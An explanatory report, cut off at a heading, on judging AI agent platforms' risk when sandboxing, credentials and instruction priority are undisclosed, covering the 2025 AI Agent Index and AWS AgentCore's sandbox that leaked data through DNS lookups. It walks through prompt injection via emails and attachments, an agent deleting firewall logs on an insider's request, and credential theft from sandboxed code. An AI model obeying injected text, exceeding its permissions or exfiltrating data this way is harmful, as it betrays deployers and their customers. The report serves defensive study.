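# Judging the risk of AI agents when the platform's workings are not disclosed

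## What a deployer needs to know about an agent platform

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running code, calling tools or using accounts, with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, process invoices and install software updates, and many rent a platform to run them instead of building one. A platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Copilot Studio, runs the agent and supplies its model, the environment for its code, its connections to other services and its built-in instructions. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an agent on a platform it did not build. The deployer's data and accounts are at risk, but the platform's operator holds many of the facts needed to judge how safe they are.

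Those facts can be hard to get. A customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asked about them on the company's public forum, re:Post, in a thread titled *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment*. The customer noted that, according to the documentation, code that a Bedrock agent writes runs in a sandboxed environment, and asked, "but what does that mean precisely?" The customer wanted to know whether the code could reach the internet or any other network resource. If it could, an agent might send out sensitive data from an attached file or the prompt.

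A forum member labeled "Expert" answered by running a test. The expert told an agent to install a software package for controlling AWS services and then list the account's virtual servers. The agent wrote the code, but the code failed, and after several runs the agent still attributed the failure to a missing internet connection. The customer thanked the expert and added that it would be "really helpful" to have this documented, to "have confidence that it won't change".

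This was not an official Amazon statement. AWS's *Frequently asked questions* describe the forum's questions and answers as crowd-sourced, and AWS writes its documentation separately. Members can become experts once they have 1,000 reputation points. A user called mn87 asked whether an expert's answer counts as official. According to the accepted reply, experts include both outsiders and AWS employees, and employees have an "aws" icon. Content that AWS has reviewed has a separate "AWS Official" badge. So the customer had a competent stranger's experiment, which showed that one way out of the sandbox was blocked on the day of the test. Part of the evidence was the agent's own explanation of why its code had failed.

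### Following one task through the platform

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle suppliers' invoices. The agent reads an email, runs code on the attached spreadsheet to add up the amounts, and writes the total into the supplier's record in an accounts database. Each step depends partly on how the platform works, which the wholesaler may not be able to see.

When the model reads the email, it has already received other text, including the system prompt. This is standing text, written by the provider or the deployer, that the model receives before the user's request. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the layers of instructions a "prompt stack", with the provider's baseline rules at the top, the deployer's instructions below them and the end user's preferences last. The instruction order is the priority among instructions from the provider, the deployer,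 the user and the material the agent reads. OpenAI publishes such an order for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The supplier's email belongs at the bottom, so the agent should process it but never follow instructions in it. A published order only states how the provider intends the model to behave, and the model may not follow it. *Prompt Governance* reviews 287 papers on system-level instructions, some of which report models following lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

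Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material an agent reads, which the agent then wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the night's emails, one of which misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to an attacker. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes a real attack email from 2025 that outside researchers reported to the company. It worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI has improved its defences since the early attacks, but it also calls prompt injection "an open challenge". It lists attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents among the places where an agent may meet hostile text, and the wholesaler's agent opens attachments from strangers all day.

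Next the agent runs code on the spreadsheet, which may happen on the provider's servers, in the deployer's own cloud account or on an employee's laptop. A sandbox is an environment meant to keep running code away from other systems, data and networks, but the term doesn't specify how much access the code still has. In the forum expert's trial, a Bedrock agent's code could not connect to AWS services at all. In AgentCore, a newer Amazon product, "Sandbox" is a network setting that gives code limited access to AWS services, including the S3 file store. A deployer would therefore be wrong to assume that the term means the same thing in both Amazon products.

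To update the record, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, token or role that proves to a service that the holder may use it. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Ideally, the wholesaler's agent holds a credential that only lets it write invoice totals. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents with much broader access, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider then asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when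 the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group.

Whose credential the agent uses matters as much as what that credential can access. In Copilot Studio, an employee who builds an agent can connect it to another service with a personal login. The agent then uses that login for everyone who talks to it, which Microsoft warns can lead to "oversharing of data or capabilities". If the wholesaler's finance director built the invoice agent this way, a warehouse clerk could ask about a supplier and get an answer drawn from the director's files. Microsoft advises using the builder's login only for low-risk tasks, such as a weather lookup, and the user's own login where access must be limited to particular people. The deployer also needs to know whether the platform checks permissions only when the agent starts or again at every action. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that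 an attacker can exploit an old approval if the platform checks only at the start.

Together these rules make up the platform's execution semantics, which determine where code runs, what credentials permit and which instruction takes priority when an agent acts. A deployer needs to know them together. OpenAI borrows a distinction from security engineering between a "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both. The supplier's email is a source, while code with network access and a credential that can alter bank details are both sinks. A wholesaler that is sure about its sinks can tolerate a good deal of doubt about its emails, but it can be sure of very little if it knows only that its code runs in "a sandbox".

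*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a deployer builds on such a platform as a joint product in which neither the deployer nor the platform provider fully controls or sees the other's contribution. The provider cannot foresee every use, and the deployer cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

### Unstated, vague, wrong or out of date

A deployer can be in the dark for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

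Sometimes the provider has published nothing. In January 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's code environment had gained major new abilities at some point in the preceding months. It could run ten more programming languages, install outside software packages and download files from the web. Willison, a software developer, could find no documentation for these changes and identified them by experiment, repeating some tests on a free account to rule out a limited preview. Direct network requests from the environment still failed, while package installations went through an intermediary server run by OpenAI. Willison also tried and failed to send private data out through the download feature, and concluded that it was probably safe, but wondered whether it would withstand a more determined specialist.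 Anyone who had assessed the tool a year earlier would have had no notice that the assessment was out of date.

Vague documentation is harder to spot because it appears to answer the question. AWS's *Generate, run, and test code for your application by enabling code interpretation* is the official guide to the feature that the forum customer asked about. In June 2026, it gave exact figures for concurrent sessions (25 per account), attached files (five) and their total size (10 megabytes). But it described isolation only as a "secure test environment" and did not mention network access, so cautious and optimistic readers could each take the phrase to confirm what they already assumed.

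A false statement does more damage than either, since it gives a careful deployer a reason to stop checking. If the guide had said that code had no network access while some route out stayed open, the customer would have had the assurance they wanted and would probably have uploaded the sensitive file. Reading more won't reveal this kind of error, which comes to light only through testing or an incident.

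A statement about the platform can also stop being true after the deployer reads it. Duffy (2026), a Copilot user writing on Microsoft's support forum, built an agent to look things up in ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. By this account, Copilot had warned a few weeks earlier that publishing the agent would use the builder's own credentials, which was what Duffy wanted. Then the option seemed to disappear, and colleagues found the agent asking them for ServiceNow logins they did not have. This is one user's report, and a setting that Duffy had overlooked might explain it. The change was also in the safer direction, from a shared login to individual ones, but it broke the tool. A change from individual logins to a shared one would have caused no complaints, because the tool would have kept working.

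These situations overlap. The ChatGPT upgrade was an undocumented change, and fast-moving products regularly make such changes. In August 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, Willison found the product "extraordinarily confusing" and said the company was still "furiously iterating". A deployer can run tests to learn what the documentation omits or states vaguely, but any later change to the product can make the results out of date. Only the provider can promise notice of a change, so no community expert could meet that part of the forum customer's request.

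### Why providers hold back and deployers ask

Most providers of large models keep their system prompts confidential. Neumann and colleagues list three justifications: the text is proprietary, publishing it could help attackers with prompt injection, and secrecy helps preserve safety constraints. Providers also want to remain free to change the product. Neumann and colleagues do not list this motive, but they observe that providers can rewrite instructions at short notice and often do so as a quick fix after something has gone wrong. If providers published a description of their prompts, each fix would break a promise or at least require them to update the documentation.

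These reasons are stronger for some facts than for others. The wording of a system prompt may well be a trade secret, but whether code can reach the internet is hardly one, since any customer can find out by trying, as the forum expert did. The security argument is stronger for details of how a defence works than for prompts. The literature that Neumann and colleagues reviewed reports consistently high success in extracting prompts, so secrecy may keep them from law-abiding deployers more reliably than from attackers. A provider can also describe what its platform does without revealing how it works. For example, "Code can reach our file store and nothing else" tells an attacker little that they couldn't learn from an hour's probing.

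Deployers need to know how an agent platform works to make ordinary decisions, such as whether to attach the payroll file or how much access a credential should grant, and to follow official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to build in only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of", including any external effects they may trigger. Taken literally, that rules out a code environment whose network access the provider has not described. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing for only nine of the 30 agents they examined, so a strict reading would rule out a good part of the market. Pressure for openness is growing, and some companies now publish their system prompts voluntarily. But many deployers still have to decide without this information, so they need to know what they can safely claim when they lack it.

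### Bounded harm

Bounded harm is a claim that damage cannot exceed a stated limit, whatever the agent does, so it requires no prediction of the agent's behavior. It must hold both when the agent misreads a spreadsheet and when an attacker fully controls the agent's decisions.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a customer service worker, human or AI, who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get refunds, and some will succeed. The worker's employer therefore uses a separate system with fixed rules to limit how much each customer can receive. If the limits are $200 per customer and $5,000 per day across all customers, the system can pay out at most $5,000 a day, however easily the worker is fooled.

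A likelihood estimate describes how often something goes wrong under test conditions. Unlike the $5,000 limit, which stays the same however many people try, it offers less assurance as attempts accumulate. If each hostile email succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 50% success rate of the 2025 attack, five emails have a 97% chance of at least one success. Even if an agent falls for only one email in a hundred, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails succeeds is 63%. These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and providers repair weaknesses.

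Safeguards that work by detection belong with the estimates. ChatGPT has one called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party and then either ask the user or block the transfer. This is useful, but when Safe Url misses a transfer, it does not limit how much information that transfer can contain.

A limit on the harm an agent can do must sit outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it, and someone must have grounds for believing that it works. It covers only the harm it is designed to prevent, so a refund cap does not stop the agent from leaking customers' addresses. The deployer can read and test a refund cap that is in its own payment system. But if the limit is that no data can leave because the code runs in a sandbox, the deployer has to rely on the platform's description of the sandbox, and faces the same question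 as the forum customer.

The wholesaler can limit some of the risk without an answer to that question. It can give the agent a database credential that can write only to the invoice total field, and set the database to keep every earlier value. At worst, every total in the table would then be wrong until someone restored the old figures, but the credential would not give access to bank details or payments. The spreadsheet's contents, however, pass through the platform's code environment. If the wholesaler does not know what that environment can reach, it can limit the severity of a leak only by limiting the sensitivity of the files it lets the agent open.

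The likelihood of a loss matters even when its size is capped, because a business that lost the full $5,000 every day would soon switch the agent off. The Australian Signals Directorate asks organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also advises them to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, until security practices and standards mature.

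## What agent developers publish: the 2025 AI Agent Index

The wholesaler could not find out what its platform's code environment can reach. The 2025 AI Agent Index gives some idea of how common that problem is. Staufer and colleagues compiled it from the public record on 30 prominent agents, noting what each developer had disclosed about the agent's design, controls and safety testing. They published it in June 2026 at FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

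### How the researchers built the Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index started from 95 candidates, found with the help of AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. It also had to be publicly available, suited to general tasks and usable without engineering skills. Finally, it had to be prominent, for example because of its search volume or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion.

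Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 13 are enterprise platforms such as Copilot Studio, 12 are chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, and 5 are browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet. Amazon Bedrock Agents was a candidate, but the list on the Index's website includes no Amazon product. The customer who asked on AWS's forum where a Bedrock agent's code runs would therefore not find an answer in the Index.

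The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 entries in all. The fields range from the price and the developer's place of incorporation to whether a user can stop the agent in the middle of a task. Seven of the authors filled them in, each taking a group of fields across all the agents so that the same person judged the same question throughout. At least one colleague reviewed each entry. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and governance documents, and opened accounts where they could to look at the interface. They ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code.

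The most relevant field here covers sandboxing and containment. It records whether the agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one), on the user's own device or somewhere else, and how that environment interacts with its surroundings. For agents that run on the developer's servers, the annotators looked for specific details beyond general infrastructure, so a remark about secure cloud hosting should not have counted.

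On 12 December 2025 the team sent every company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Only 23% responded, and only four of 30 commented substantively. Companies that didn't reply may have agreed with their entries or may not have read the email over the holidays, so the check adds little assurance for most of the 30. All entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025.

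### Where the public record runs out

Eight of the 45 fields deal with safety, which gives 240 entries across the 30 agents. The annotators found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Enterprise agents had the highest share of empty entries, at 69 of 104 (66%), followed by browser agents at 24 of 40 (60%) and chat agents at 42 of 96 (44%). Enterprise platforms are also the ones that businesses connect to their records, and eight of the 13 act through links to customer databases and can update them.

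The order of the first two is uncertain. A February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, put browser agents ahead, at 64% to 63%, and the researchers later revised their figures. Chat agents were well below both before and after the revision.

The total of 135 is a crude measure. One of the eight fields records scores on capability benchmarks, which have little to do with safety. Another records known incidents, and an empty entry may only mean that nobody has reported one. The total also gives a bug bounty program the same weight as a sandbox.

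The Index's containment field lists documented sandboxing for nine agents, mainly developer tools and browser agents. For seven of the 13 enterprise platforms, developers describe guardrails that the customer can set up, such as filters or approval steps, but no sandboxing or containment. A customer who turns on all of these guardrails might still not know where the agent's code runs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety fields. It works in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. By default it can only read files, and it asks for approval before editing them or running commands. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. The user can also turn on a sandbox that isolates commands from the network and from other files. A deployer who reads this knows which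 limits are meant to apply by default and which one must be turned on.

Comet is close to the other extreme. It carries out a user's task without approval steps, and the annotators found no containment measures apart from defences against prompt injection. Security researchers reported several prompt injection weaknesses in it during 2025. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had the least safety information overall, each with information in only one of the eight safety fields.

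Gaps also affect what a deployer can do after something goes wrong. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four have no documented way, even though they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, IBM's watsonx, n8n and HubSpot's Breeze. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

### System cards and test results

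A system card is a developer's published report on a system's design, tests and known risks. Most cards describe only a model, without the tools, memory and permissions that make it an agent. Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge release that safety-critical behaviour comes from those additions as well as from the model. A model with write access to a database can act on a mistake that would only produce bad text in a chat window.

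Staufer and colleagues count four systems with cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the same paper they describe ChatGPT Agent as one of only two with a dedicated card, the other being Google's. Their entry for Claude Code cites the Claude Opus 4.5 model's card, which has a section on the misuse of agents. If a section in a model's card does not qualify, the count is nearer two. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and only these four of the 13 have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

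Test results are scarce too. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there is no information on third-party testing for 23. The paper names only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as having documented third-party testing. Staufer calls the contrast with what developers publish about capabilities a weaker form of "safety washing". The contrast holds for product features, which every developer advertises, but it is much smaller for measurements. Developers report capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for at most five, so they publish neither for most agents.

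Even a full card gives a deployer only part of the information needed to judge an agent's risk. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers compliance with usage policies, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, factual errors, fairness, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Most of this concerns how the agent tends to behave or what it can do, which helps a deployer estimate how often things will go wrong. The most harm the agent could do depends on other facts, such as the "limited network access" of the terminal in which ChatGPT Agent runs commands.

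### HubSpot's Breeze agents

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Breeze product lets businesses build agents that use their customer data. The user fills in a ready-made prompt template and writes no code. The user directs most of the work while designing the agent, but after deployment the agent can start by itself when a record changes or another event occurs. Breeze requires human approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without that approval.

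At least three companies shape what such an agent does. OpenAI supplies the models. HubSpot's software chooses which one to use, and HubSpot also writes the template and runs the system that connects the model to its tools. The customer adds instructions, data, triggers and permissions.

Suppose a Breeze agent emails a buyer a discount that the business using the agent never meant to offer. The business can check its instructions and price list, but not how the model arrived at the figure. HubSpot knows its template and tools, but it may see only part of how the business has deployed the agent, and it could not have known the business's discount policy in advance. OpenAI tested its model without this template or price list. Each company could truthfully report that its own part worked as designed, but the combination would have gone untested unless the business tried out the finished agent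 before letting it email buyers.

Staufer and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that Breeze's agents work mainly on internal databases and the organisation's own tools, which they describe as "a natural sandbox that limits external impact". That description suits an agent that only tidies records, but it fits some of Breeze's features poorly. HubSpot's trust page, *Breeze Agents*, lists a Data Agent that draws on emails, documents and the web, a Prospecting Agent that carries out personalised sales outreach and a Customer Agent that resolves support tickets. Agents like these read text from strangers or send messages to them, so in OpenAI's terms they have sources and sinks outside the company. Even an agent confined to the customer database could do serious damage, since that database may be the most valuable thing the business owns.

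HubSpot publishes some evidence of care. It uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools for language models, and the security firm PacketLabs has tried to break into the product, though Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results of that test. The company also holds general security certificates. Its trust page lists the same three frameworks under "Security Controls" for each feature: one for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency, and two lists of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Customers can learn from these names which risks HubSpot considered, but not where an agent runs or what stops it.

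### What an empty field can and cannot prove

The annotators wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. The 21 agents without documented sandboxing may therefore include some that are well isolated, since a developer might keep the details internal or share them only with paying customers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations, as well as documents in languages other than English and Mandarin.

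The 2025 AI Agent Index lists nine documented sandboxes, but its team did not try to escape any of them, so the entries don't show that the sandboxes work. Entries that contain any information average 14 words, so even an accurate one can omit an exception that matters to a particular deployer.

The Index is good evidence about what developers disclose but weak evidence about how safe their agents are. A deployer who relied on public documents at the end of 2025 would have found containment information for fewer than a third of these agents, which supports the Index's view that voluntary reporting has fallen short. The Index cannot be used to rank the products, because an agent with one filled safety field could be better contained than an agent with seven.

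### Evidence since the Index

The 2025 edition was still the current one on the project's website in June 2026. Since then the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has gathered information of a different kind. Under its voluntary *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, organisations report on how they manage AI risks. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post from December 2026, summarises 31 of these reports. Twenty-six of the organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those describe specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover an agent's tools, data, connected systems and surroundings as well as its model. One of the eight is a business in the smallest size class, which checks what each AI tool "could do without human action", so the practice does not need a large staff. The organisations volunteered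 and described themselves, so the results probably look better than actual practice. The figures also cannot show whether disclosure has improved, because they describe a different group from the Index's 30 products.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks more closely at four large vendors, using documentation saved in May 2026. It covers 20 controls that can operate while a model is in use, including the sandbox for an agent's tools. Ansari concludes that OpenAI provides the clearest ready-made sandbox, while the other three mostly give customers guidance on building their own.

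| Vendor | Who supplies the sandbox, according to Ansari | What the vendor offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | An isolated environment with its own files, command shell and installed software |
| Anthropic | The customer | Tool definitions for running commands and editing files, and a sample setup for agents that operate a computer |
| AWS Bedrock | The customer | Access rules that limit which tools an agent may use |
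| Google Vertex AI | The customer | A network perimeter, and a code-execution tool with usage quotas |

The evidence for the OpenAI and Anthropic rows is firmer than for the Google and AWS rows. Google's quotas include a limit of 1,000 executions a minute in a "sandbox environment", which suggests that Google runs one itself. AWS's guide to code interpretation describes a test environment for code that a Bedrock agent writes, so AWS supplies at least that one. Ansari searched the vendors' documents by keyword and judged AWS from a single user guide of about 4,800 pages, which may explain the omission. Whether a vendor provides a sandbox can also vary between its products. Anthropic includes one in Claude Code but leaves sandboxing to customers who build on its command-line tool, so a deployer has to ask about the specific product it is using.

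A deployer that builds its own sandbox can inspect it, test it and decide when it changes, whereas one that uses the vendor's has to trust a description. But building a sandbox takes skill and time, and a small business may do it badly. A deployer is worst off if it wrongly assumes that the vendor supplies a sandbox, because then there may be none.

Permissions for an agent's actions are more uniform. All four vendors let a developer define the format of each tool call, for example by requiring a refund request to contain an account number and an amount. This check catches malformed requests, but a correctly formatted request to refund the wrong customer passes unless the developer adds a rule or requires a person's approval. Anthropic has confirmation steps for agents that operate a computer, and OpenAI's development kit supports human approval.

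Ansari rates both the sandboxing and the permission controls as "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. Proof that a control is working is much harder to get. Ansari writes that "primitives are common, independently auditable and adversary-resistant mechanisms are rare". Special hardware can produce a cryptographic statement of which code ran inside a protected area, and Google and AWS both sell this kind of infrastructure, but none of the four vendors offers such proof through the interface customers use to run models.

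## Amazon's code sandbox that could still reach the outside

For months in 2025, AWS wrongly described the sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for AI agents. The forum thread *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment* concerned a different Amazon product. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, dates AgentCore's preview to 16 July 2025 and its general release to 13 October.

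An agent analysing a spreadsheet often does better by writing a short program than by having its model guess the answer. Code Interpreter runs the program in a small virtual machine that AWS creates for the session. AWS acknowledged in *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* that code from agents can compromise data, and told customers that the service "helps you avoid running into these issues".

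A customer who sets up an interpreter chooses a role to serve as the code's credential. The customer also chooses one of three network modes:

- **Public:** the code can reach the whole internet.
- **Sandbox:** the code can use Amazon's S3 file store, but AWS originally promised "complete isolation with no external access".
- **Private network, or "VPC":** the code joins a network that the customer controls, where it can reach internal databases and services under the customer's own traffic rules.

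Researchers found that sandbox mode still allowed one kind of outbound traffic, through which data could leave.

### From the first report to the repair

The security company BeyondTrust reported the gap to AWS and later published a timeline in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap |
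| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduces the finding |
| 22 October 2025 | AWS reproduces a fuller demonstration and acknowledges its impact |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled the fix back |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS says it will change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the gap |

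Most of these dates come from BeyondTrust alone. In its public statement, AWS thanks BeyondTrust's researcher and confirms the documentation change, but gives no dates. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* attributes the rollback to technical issues, but the message BeyondTrust quotes mentions only "other factors". A second research team, Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same gap on 17 November, the day BeyondTrust learned of the rollback.

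The evidence for the April repair includes an independent test by Gebala, a cloud specialist, who ran code in all three modes on 26 April and found that sandbox mode no longer let the traffic out. Gebala thought AWS had made the change before Unit 42 published its research on 7 April, but had not tested it earlier, so BeyondTrust's date is better supported.

AWS opened AgentCore to all customers 39 days after reproducing the first report. It declined to close the gap in December, then closed it 30 days after BeyondTrust went public. Publicity may have sped up the fix, but AWS had already promised Unit 42 some internal fixes in January. If those included this one, the work began before the press coverage.

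### The old and new wording

AWS originally promised "complete isolation with no external network access", according to CSO Online's *AWS Bedrock’s ‘isolated’ sandbox comes with a DNS escape hatch* (2026). It later changed this to "limited external network access". A customer could have tested the original claim and found it false. The new wording is true but fits almost any sandbox, so it gives a deployer little to rely on.

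Unit 42 quotes a more useful version, from which a specialist would have known what to ask next. In it, AWS stated that the code could reach S3 and "perform DNS resolution". Computers use DNS to find the internet address behind a name, and sandbox mode had left these lookups open.

AWS's *Resource management*, a later guide, describes sandbox mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services" and does not mention DNS. The omission probably reflects the April repair, since Gebala found that sandboxed code could still look up Amazon's own services but not outside names. The guide is still inconsistent about the modes, first telling customers to choose between sandbox and public and then listing all three.

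The original promise was never literally true, because AWS's own documentation also showed sandboxed code using S3. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reconciles the two by pointing to the word "external", since S3 is Amazon's own service. A careful deployer might therefore have wrongly concluded that code could reach only Amazon's storage.

Other people had repeated the promise, including in Tutorials Dojo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Cheat Sheet* (2025), a study guide last updated on 2 December, which said the code ran with "no external network access". AWS could not correct these copies, only its own page. According to Gebala, the gap received no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because the behaviour counted as documented. A security team that relied on CVE for warnings would not have been warned about it.

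### Intended behaviour or broken promise

In a statement that BeyondTrust reproduces, AWS said its services were "operating as expected". It said sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups "to support successful execution of S3 operations", and that customers who wanted complete isolation could choose the private network. This explanation has some merit, because code has to look up S3's address before it can connect, and BeyondTrust agrees that storage access from the sandbox was a key customer requirement.

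BeyondTrust complains that AWS clearly led customers to expect isolation and the product did not provide it. Unit 42 adds that customers who trust the sandbox label often give interpreters powerful roles that they would never allow in public mode. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but the behaviour would have been reasonable, because broad read access is much less dangerous if no data can leave.

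In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, argued that the lesson was that a barrier around an agent's code is not enough protection, not "that AWS shipped a bug". Jason Soroko of Sectigo, another security company, told administrators to list their interpreters and move those with critical data to the private network. However, Gebala found that the standard command for listing interpreters leaves out the ready-made one that AWS supplies.

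AWS's technical argument explains why the sandbox needed some lookups, but not why it allowed lookups of any name on the internet. After the April repair, Gebala's sandboxed code could still connect to S3 while outside lookups failed, so storage access did not require unrestricted lookups. The rollback suggests that the narrower design was hard to build. That is a fair reason for delay but a poor reason to call the original behaviour expected, especially as AWS had deployed a fix, promised "a more robust solution" and scored the problem's severity at 7.5 out of 10. The critics are right that customers had only AWS's written promise to go on, whatever its engineers intended.

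AWS's advice to use the private network could also mislead deployers. In its statement, AWS promises that this mode "provides complete network isolation", but Gebala set up a private network with no internet connection and found that code inside it could still look up outside names. The lookups stopped only after Gebala added a DNS filter, which AWS charges for separately. This was one person's test in one AWS region, and Gebala did not try to send any data out. AWS had mentioned the filter to Unit 42, and its public statement refers to control over DNS, so a thorough reader could have learned what to do. But after 15 April, a deployer who had followed the March advice without adding the filter was less protected against this kind of leak than one who had stayed in sandbox mode.

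AWS's automated compliance check would not catch a private network without DNS filtering, because it has no setting for that filtering. According to AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an interpreter fails if it is in public mode or in sandbox mode, which AWS described in its statement as "ideal for production workloads that rely on S3 data".

### What the code inside could read

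A sandbox can leak only data that the code inside it can read, including any files and text the agent brings into the session and any data the interpreter's role permits it to access.

AWS offers a Starter Toolkit that sets up agents quickly. According to BeyondTrust, the toolkit's default role could read every S3 file store in the customer's account. It also had full access to DynamoDB, a database service, and to Secrets Manager, where customers keep passwords and keys. Fisher (2026), in *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*, stresses that AWS shipped the role with these permissions and that no developer had added them by mistake.

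That list of permissions warrants some caution. AWS's toolkit guide, *Runtime Permissions*, includes the policy for the role that the toolkit creates if the customer doesn't name one. That policy covers software images, logs and calls to AI models, but not S3, DynamoDB or Secrets Manager. BeyondTrust may have examined a different role or an earlier version.

Unit 42 found that the toolkit's automatically created role was too broad in other ways. An agent with this role could read the stored memory of every other agent in the account, download every agent's software image and run code in every interpreter. AWS's guide confirms the access to images. The access to interpreters is the least obvious danger, because each interpreter has its own role. An agent with few permissions could run code in an interpreter that has many, so a deployer who checked only the agent's role would underestimate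 what the agent could reach.

Customers could also create the problem themselves by using one role for several parts of AgentCore, which BeyondTrust notes is possible. The part that connects agents to other tools may need stored passwords. If the customer reuses that part's role for a code interpreter, the interpreter gets access to the passwords too, even though it doesn't need them.

AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles did not follow least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a task needs, and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to the documentation that the roles were for development and testing. AWS now gives similar advice in *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* about the permissions people use to deploy agents. These warnings help new customers who read them, but they do not reduce the access of roles that existing customers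 already use.

Sandbox mode did not reduce the role's permissions, either. Sonrai Security showed that someone who could run code in a sandboxed interpreter could take its credential and use it elsewhere, including with services the sandbox could not reach. AWS replied that access to the credential was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles' permissions. It then published a page explaining the risk.

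### Which conclusions failed and which held

Suppose the wholesaler had run its invoice agent in sandbox mode in October 2025, and a hostile spreadsheet had taken control of the agent's code. Data could still have left the sandbox. Sonrai Security's finding shows that the role's access to other services also mattered, so the wholesaler would have been wrong to dismiss it on the grounds that sandboxed code could connect only to S3.

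A conclusion based on the role's permissions would have remained correct. If the role could read only the invoice folder, the attacker could have taken those invoices and anything else in the session, but could not have reached payroll files in another folder by this route. The wholesaler would still have had to trust AWS to enforce the role's limits, but it could have read the policy and tested it. None of the researchers found code that exceeded its role's permissions.

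This limit depends on the role's permissions. With the permissions that BeyondTrust lists, the attacker could have read every file in S3, every record in DynamoDB, and the passwords in Secrets Manager. The passwords are the worst to lose because they may give access to systems outside AWS that the role doesn't cover. A deployer who wants to know the most that could leak therefore has to check what each credential the code can read gives access to.

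The separation between customers also held. None of the three research teams reported reaching another customer's data, and BeyondTrust praised AWS for running each interpreter in a full virtual machine, which it considered stronger isolation than some competitors provide.

None of them described an attack on a real customer either, but a deployer may struggle to rule one out. AWS does not log the use of code interpreters by default, according to Sonrai Security, and anything an intruder does with a stolen credential appears in the logs under the interpreter's identity. A company that used sandbox mode before the repair without turning on the extra logging may never learn whether data left the sandbox. It can still check what the interpreter's role permitted at the time and treat that as the most it could have lost directly.

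## Google's public API keys that became keys to Gemini

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. Many owners of Google API keys would have misjudged what their keys permitted, because the keys gained new powers after the owners had published them. They could now be used to access Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and files the owner had stored for Gemini to use.

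### Why the keys were on public web pages

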